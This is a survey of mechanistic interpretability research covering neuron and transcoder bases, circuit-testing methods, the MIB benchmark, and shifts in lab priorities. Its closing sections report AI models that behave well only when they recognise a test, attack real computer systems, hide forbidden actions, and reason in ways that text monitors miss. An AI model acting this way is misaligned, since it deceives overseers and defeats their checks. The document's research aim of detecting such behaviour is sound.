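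On this view, most neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and gained others connected to it during training. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final meanings look unrelated only if you haven't seen the steps between them. Superposition would instead put unrelated meanings in the same neuron.

Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's activations by the circuits they took part in, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates. They also had AI agents write descriptions and tested them in three ways:

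- **Detection:** given the description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95 per cent accuracy.
- **Simulation:** activations predicted from the description, token by token, repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- **Writing:** agents could use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

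The detection test was easy because it compared the neuron's texts with random text, and even a vague description such as "place names" would rule out most random passages. The simulation test was harder, but it covered only strong activations.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a direction promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, although it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Its automated description doesn't mention "John".

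Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers one of the older objections. The objection about facts is partly right, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

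Neurons also have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on the texts that activated them and on their outputs, without training on labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

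There is good evidence that people can name many neurons by their strong activations, but the evidence is weaker for the rest of a neuron's range. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's texts from another's. Neurons matched transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the texts covered the whole range. The choice of texts also matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in untested situations, where a description based on familiar prompts may fail.

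### What transcoders learn beyond neurons

If neurons are so readable, a transcoder's features might just duplicate them. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). These "neuron features" are a minority of each dictionary, but they fire often. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they account for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations, depending on the model's size.

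Neuron features also make up much of what different training runs agree on. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 20,480 neuron poles, two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different seeds, had about 22,000 features in common. About half of these were neuron features. Neuron features also supplied nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's slopes. This agreement was about 0.3 (1 would be perfect) for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for the other features.

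Some of the other features are useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, and the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while neurons in dense models almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. The transcoder has clean "red" features there, each combining two to four neurons. Transcoders may therefore still be better for very specific concepts and for early layers, where neuron features are rare.

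Evidence on whether neurons or transcoders are more faithful is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the strongest neurons in each layer replaced the MLPs poorly until they trained a linear map to correct the output. With that correction, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders had a higher replacement score than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

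A compromise is to build each feature from a few neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) does this by factorising a table of activations into sparse combinations of neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) instead splits a single neuron's weights into parts that each promote a coherent set of words, without running the model on any text.

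### Making the model itself sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that its own parts are easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a learned gate to every attention connection between two tokens. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original value. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B ended up using 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

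After retraining, circuits that explained 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a letter in a repeated string, compared with 61 in the original. The method leaves the MLPs as they were, so researchers still have to choose between neurons and learned features there. It is most attractive to someone who can deploy the retrained model in place of the original.

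### Choosing a basis

| | Neurons | SAEs and transcoders | Sparse attention training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No training | Training for each layer, unless someone has published a set | Retraining the model |
| Error terms | None if every neuron stays in | Error nodes at every site | None, but the model has changed |
| Number of units | Hundreds for a narrow task, thousands per layer for ordinary text | Usually dozens or hundreds per layer and token | Fewer heads and far fewer connections |
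| Ease of naming | Good for strong activations | Better for specific phrases and weaker activations | Attention is easier to follow, MLPs are unchanged |

For an MLP in the middle or late layers, it makes sense to start with neurons, especially if the model has no published transcoders or is still being trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about the 64 strongest neurons per layer and treating each neuron's two poles as separate units. A transcoder is worth the extra effort if the important neurons are hard to describe or the behaviour depends on specific phrases.

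The residual stream has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress many features into the stream but not into MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, SAEs are still needed to read what the stream carries between layers, even where neurons are enough to describe what each MLP adds.

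## How is a claim about a mechanism tested, and how well do such claims hold up?

Researchers can use the same circuit diagram to claim only that its parts have some effect on the answer, or to claim that the model always works this way. The table lists five such claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a test and a result that would count against it.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
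|---|---|---|
| This part affects the metric | Patch it on new pairs of prompts | The metric stays the same, even with possible backups ablated |
| This set of parts is sufficient | Ablate everything else | The behaviour disappears, or random sets of the same size preserve it as well |
| This set is needed | Ablate the set | The behaviour survives, or ablating a random set does as much damage |
| These parts compute this variable | Change only the variable's value inside the model | The output stays the same, or changes to something the claim did not predict |
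| This is how the model does it in general | Repeat the tests on new wordings and related tasks | The circuit fails there, or other parts take over |

The measurement itself tests the weakest claim. Zhang and Wang treat activation patching as the gold standard, so a gradient score is a prediction that patching can confirm or refute.

A weaker claim about a mechanism can be right even when a stronger one is wrong. Wang and colleagues were right that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on a position signal, but the later experiments with "and" contradicted their suggestion that the signal encodes the distance between two names.

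### Why a high faithfulness score is weak evidence

Faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own, is usually averaged over many prompts, which can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's metric is 4.0 on each of two prompts and the fully ablated model's is 0. A circuit that scores 7.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on the other also averages 4.0, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though it is off by 3.0 on both prompts.

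Scores for single prompts can mislead in the other direction, making a circuit look worse than it is. If the full model scores 0.6, the ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is 0.4/0.1 = 4, which looks terrible, but the circuit's score is only 0.3 from the model's. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that large swings between prompts are mostly benign, because the worst scores often come from the definition of faithfulness. It would therefore help to report the plain difference between circuit and model on each prompt alongside the average ratio.

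The ablation matters as much as the averaging, because it determines what the circuit has to supply. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. A circuit could do that well without the heads that distinguish Mary from John. Circuit size also affects the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examine these measures in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*.

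### Testing a circuit against random ones

A faithfulness score of 0.8 is easier to interpret when compared with the score of an arbitrary circuit of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turns this comparison into formal tests of whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal, where minimal means that it has no redundant parts.

A simple version of the sufficiency test starts from the null hypothesis that the circuit is no better than a random one. The researcher draws, say, 99 random circuits of the same size and measures the faithfulness of each. If two of them do at least as well as the proposed circuit, then

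p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03

so a circuit picked at random would have ranked this high about 3 per cent of the time. For necessity, the researcher ablates each circuit and compares the damage. Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six published circuits. Those that somebody had deliberately built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

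A proposed circuit can easily outperform random ones, however. The IOI circuit works through a chain of heads, and a random selection will almost always break such a chain somewhere. Passing the test shows that the researcher found something, but it doesn't rule out a better circuit or an equally good one with different parts.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a stricter control for necessity. The random set has the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit and contains none of the circuit's own parts. The score is

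necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model gets 90 per cent of answers right when intact, 65 per cent with the random set removed and 20 per cent with the circuit removed, necessity is (65 − 20)/90 = 0.5. Counting the whole drop from 90 to 20 would include damage that removing almost any components would cause. On five of the study's six tasks, circuits of heads and MLP blocks scored clearly above zero. On the sixth, Boolean logic, the score was low, even though mostly the same components ranked highly on every prompt.

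### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so researchers could compare methods on the same models, prompts and counterfactuals. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

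One track tests how well methods find circuits. It plots the faithfulness of a method's circuits against their size, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections upwards. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is higher when the method finds parts that help the model answer correctly. The area between the curve and the line at 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is lower when the circuits behave more like the full model, including where the model's parts work against the right answer.

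A circuit can perform a task well without matching the model's behavior. On IOI in Gemma, circuits chosen by a form of integrated gradients had a CPR of 3.20, so their average faithfulness over all circuit sizes was more than three times that of a perfect copy of the model. These circuits describe the model poorly because they perform the task more decisively than it does.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a public competition on the benchmark. The table gives the CMD of several methods, where 0 is best. EAP is edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients.

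| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | Easy ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| EAP with counterfactuals | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG along the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG with better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not tested |

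All the attribution methods easily beat random circuits. The random circuits were close to useless, since a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half the model would score about 0.75. Mueller and colleagues had found that attribution and learned masks were the best ways to find circuits, and the competition's strongest entries built on both.

Some edges help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so the entry in the last row, from Nikankin and colleagues, repeatedly resamples the training prompts and discards edges whose score keeps changing sign. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several attribution methods and a learned mask, which gave the best CPR overall. No entry was reliable on every task and model. The edge-selection method failed on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP did well. A method that scores whole paths instead of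 single edges had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen.

The scores also give little weight to circuits small enough to read. A method whose circuits for GPT-2 small recovered none of the model's performance at up to 0.5 per cent of the edges (162 edges), but matched the model perfectly from 1 per cent on, would still have a CMD below 0.01.

MIB includes one model whose circuit is known, because Mueller and colleagues trained it to perform IOI with that circuit. The best method in the competition's table gave a true edge a higher score than an edge outside the circuit 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for random scores. Plain EAP reached 73 per cent and EAP-IG along the inputs 71 per cent. Methods with almost perfect faithfulness on IOI therefore still misrank many edges in this model.

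### Does a direction carry the variable?

MIB's other track tests claims about what a part of the model represents. For example, a multiple-choice question might have options labelled A to D, with the correct option, "brown", in fourth place. A researcher might think that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter there. In the counterfactual version of the question, the correct option is second and the labels are W to Z. Moving the information in an activation from the counterfactual run into the original run should make the model answer "B" if the activation carries the position, or "X" if it carries the letter itself. Checking only that the answer is no longer "D" would not distinguish the two.

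The strongest method for this track was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap. If b is the activation on the original input, s the activation on the counterfactual, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, the model continues from

b + R Rᵀ (s − b)

Training adjusts R until the outputs match the researcher's prediction. With b = (1, 2), s = (3, 5) and a single direction (0.6, 0.8), the difference s − b is (2, 3) and its projection onto that direction is 3.6. The new activation is therefore (1, 2) + 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.16, 4.88). The component of b at right angles to the direction does not change.

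Swapping SAE features worked no better than swapping the raw coordinates of the activation. DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it trains on examples of the intervention that the benchmark tests, while an SAE learns its features without labels. Raw coordinates have no such advantage, so the tie with them is stronger evidence against SAEs than the comparison with DAS. The tie may not hold for every SAE, since the ones that Makelov and colleagues trained on the task itself did much better than the ones they trained on web text.

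In the competition, one team improved on the earlier scores with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Non-linear maps need extra care because a flexible enough one could itself compute the variable from whatever the activation contains. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the map.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

A circuit for addition can pass tests of sufficiency and necessity and still be a poor account of addition if it changes from one sum to the next, or if the same parts are also necessary for answering science questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for both problems on addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC. It covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

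For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10 per cent of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit. Parts selected for at least half the prompts formed the task's circuit. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, so if 17 of 20 parts belong to it, reuse is 85 per cent. To measure specificity, the researchers ablated the task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the drops in accuracy on 200 new prompts.

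| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage from the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra damage from the task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific to the task. Circuits of neurons were specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Their specificity fits what Han and colleagues found in much larger models. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about equally specific.

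In one exception, ablating the parts that only the addition circuit contained removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. In another, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged, so this circuit failed the most basic test of necessity.

The lack of specificity arises partly because a whole MLP block counts as one part. In the Gemma models, more than 93 per cent of the parts in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit with a tenth of them has 23 parts and would include over 20 of the model's 26 MLPs. Removing that many would ruin the model's performance on almost any task. The result is a serious problem for automated circuits of this kind, but it matters less for the original IOI circuit, which contains only attention heads.

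One reply is that circuits ought to overlap, because a model may have general mechanisms for finding and copying information, and these shared parts may be worth studying. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Researchers had earlier found that in GPT-2 Medium, IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78 per cent of their heads, and took this as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. But the overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions suggests that shared parts can also be ones the model needs for nearly everything.

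Differences in names can partly explain why circuits for different IOI prompts share few neurons. Many neurons respond to particular words, so a circuit for one prompt will contain neurons for "Mary" or "John" that are irrelevant to prompts with other names. A description by role, such as "neurons for the repeated name", might be stable even if the list of neurons is not. Researchers would have to define those roles before looking at each new prompt and then test them, since otherwise almost any set of neurons could fit.

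### New prompts, new settings and rival circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as an estimate from a sample, which can vary with the sample chosen. They found that the circuits changed considerably with the prompts and the discovery method's settings. Most circuit papers report a single diagram without a margin of error.

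Wu and colleagues reply that not all this variation is equally worrying. Some of it comes from sampling, when a new batch of similar prompts gives a different circuit. Their method, CEAP, improves on EAP-IG and substantially reduces this sampling variation. But they also find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model, so estimating each circuit better would not make the circuits agree.

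If that is right, "the IOI circuit" is the circuit for only a few sentence templates, and a claim about how the model identifies indirect objects in general needs tests on many more. Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that models may be inherently hard to steer because people can express a task in countless ways and no single circuit may control them all. That conclusion is less certain, since different circuits can still pass through a common point. For example, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that several source languages share features for translation into English.

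The discovery method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Someone who compared circuits from different papers without checking the method could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks or models.

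Two methods can find different circuits for the same behavior without either method being wrong. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the right verb on their own, two researchers could publish faithful circuits that share no components.

Méloux and colleagues examined whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict and control a model. That standard is reasonable for many uses, but meeting it doesn't justify claiming that an explanation is the only correct one.

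### SAEs against simple baselines

Circuits are also supposed to be useful, but simpler methods have often done the same jobs better. On AxBench, prompting steered Gemma-2-9B far better than SAE features did, even after Arad and colleagues had selected the most promising features. AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in text, and on that test SAE features did worse than a direction computed from the difference between average activations with and without the concept. A later paper disputes the steering result in its title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*. Arad and colleagues also improved steering by selecting features better, which shows that SAE features had done poorly partly because of how they were chosen.

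Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reached a similar conclusion, which Kramár and others on the team published in 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because a person could see what the classifier relied on, but it mostly did not. SAEs also performed poorly at unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model.

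The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features for whether the model knows facts about a person. It thinks researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. SHIFT, a feature-removal method, falls between these two cases because Marks and colleagues knew they wanted to remove irrelevant information but had no labelled data that separated gender from profession.

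### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. SAE reconstruction errors showed no sign of disappearing, self-repair made interventions hard to interpret, and most existing methods worked poorly on agents that take many steps and write long chains of reasoning.

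The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. For months it had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how small the error needed to be. It now wants each project to have a "proxy task", a test that has a clear result and bears on a larger goal, and it wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

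Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not work better. On the scale of claims above, this result requires only that a direction affects the output in the expected way, not an understanding of how the model recognises a test.

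A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have planned theirs that way. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. The team does leave room for curiosity by recommending that researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that can test what they found. Two weeks is probably not enough for a new idea about how networks represent information.

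Anthropic made a comparable change a year later. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to explain models completely by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, but his reasons are mostly about what models now do. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

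Tools that translate activations into text are receiving more attention. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

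*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new approach, objects that these tools provide neither understanding nor dependable control. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the model that writes the description may make up thoughts that the model being studied never had. It also argues that requiring interpretability to beat simpler methods on every task would favor work that passes that test, whether or not it explains anything. Cammarata thinks the older goal is more attainable than many had feared, because people can study a network's neurons directly.

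Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, only for allowing a good reconstruction. They therefore checked the audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.
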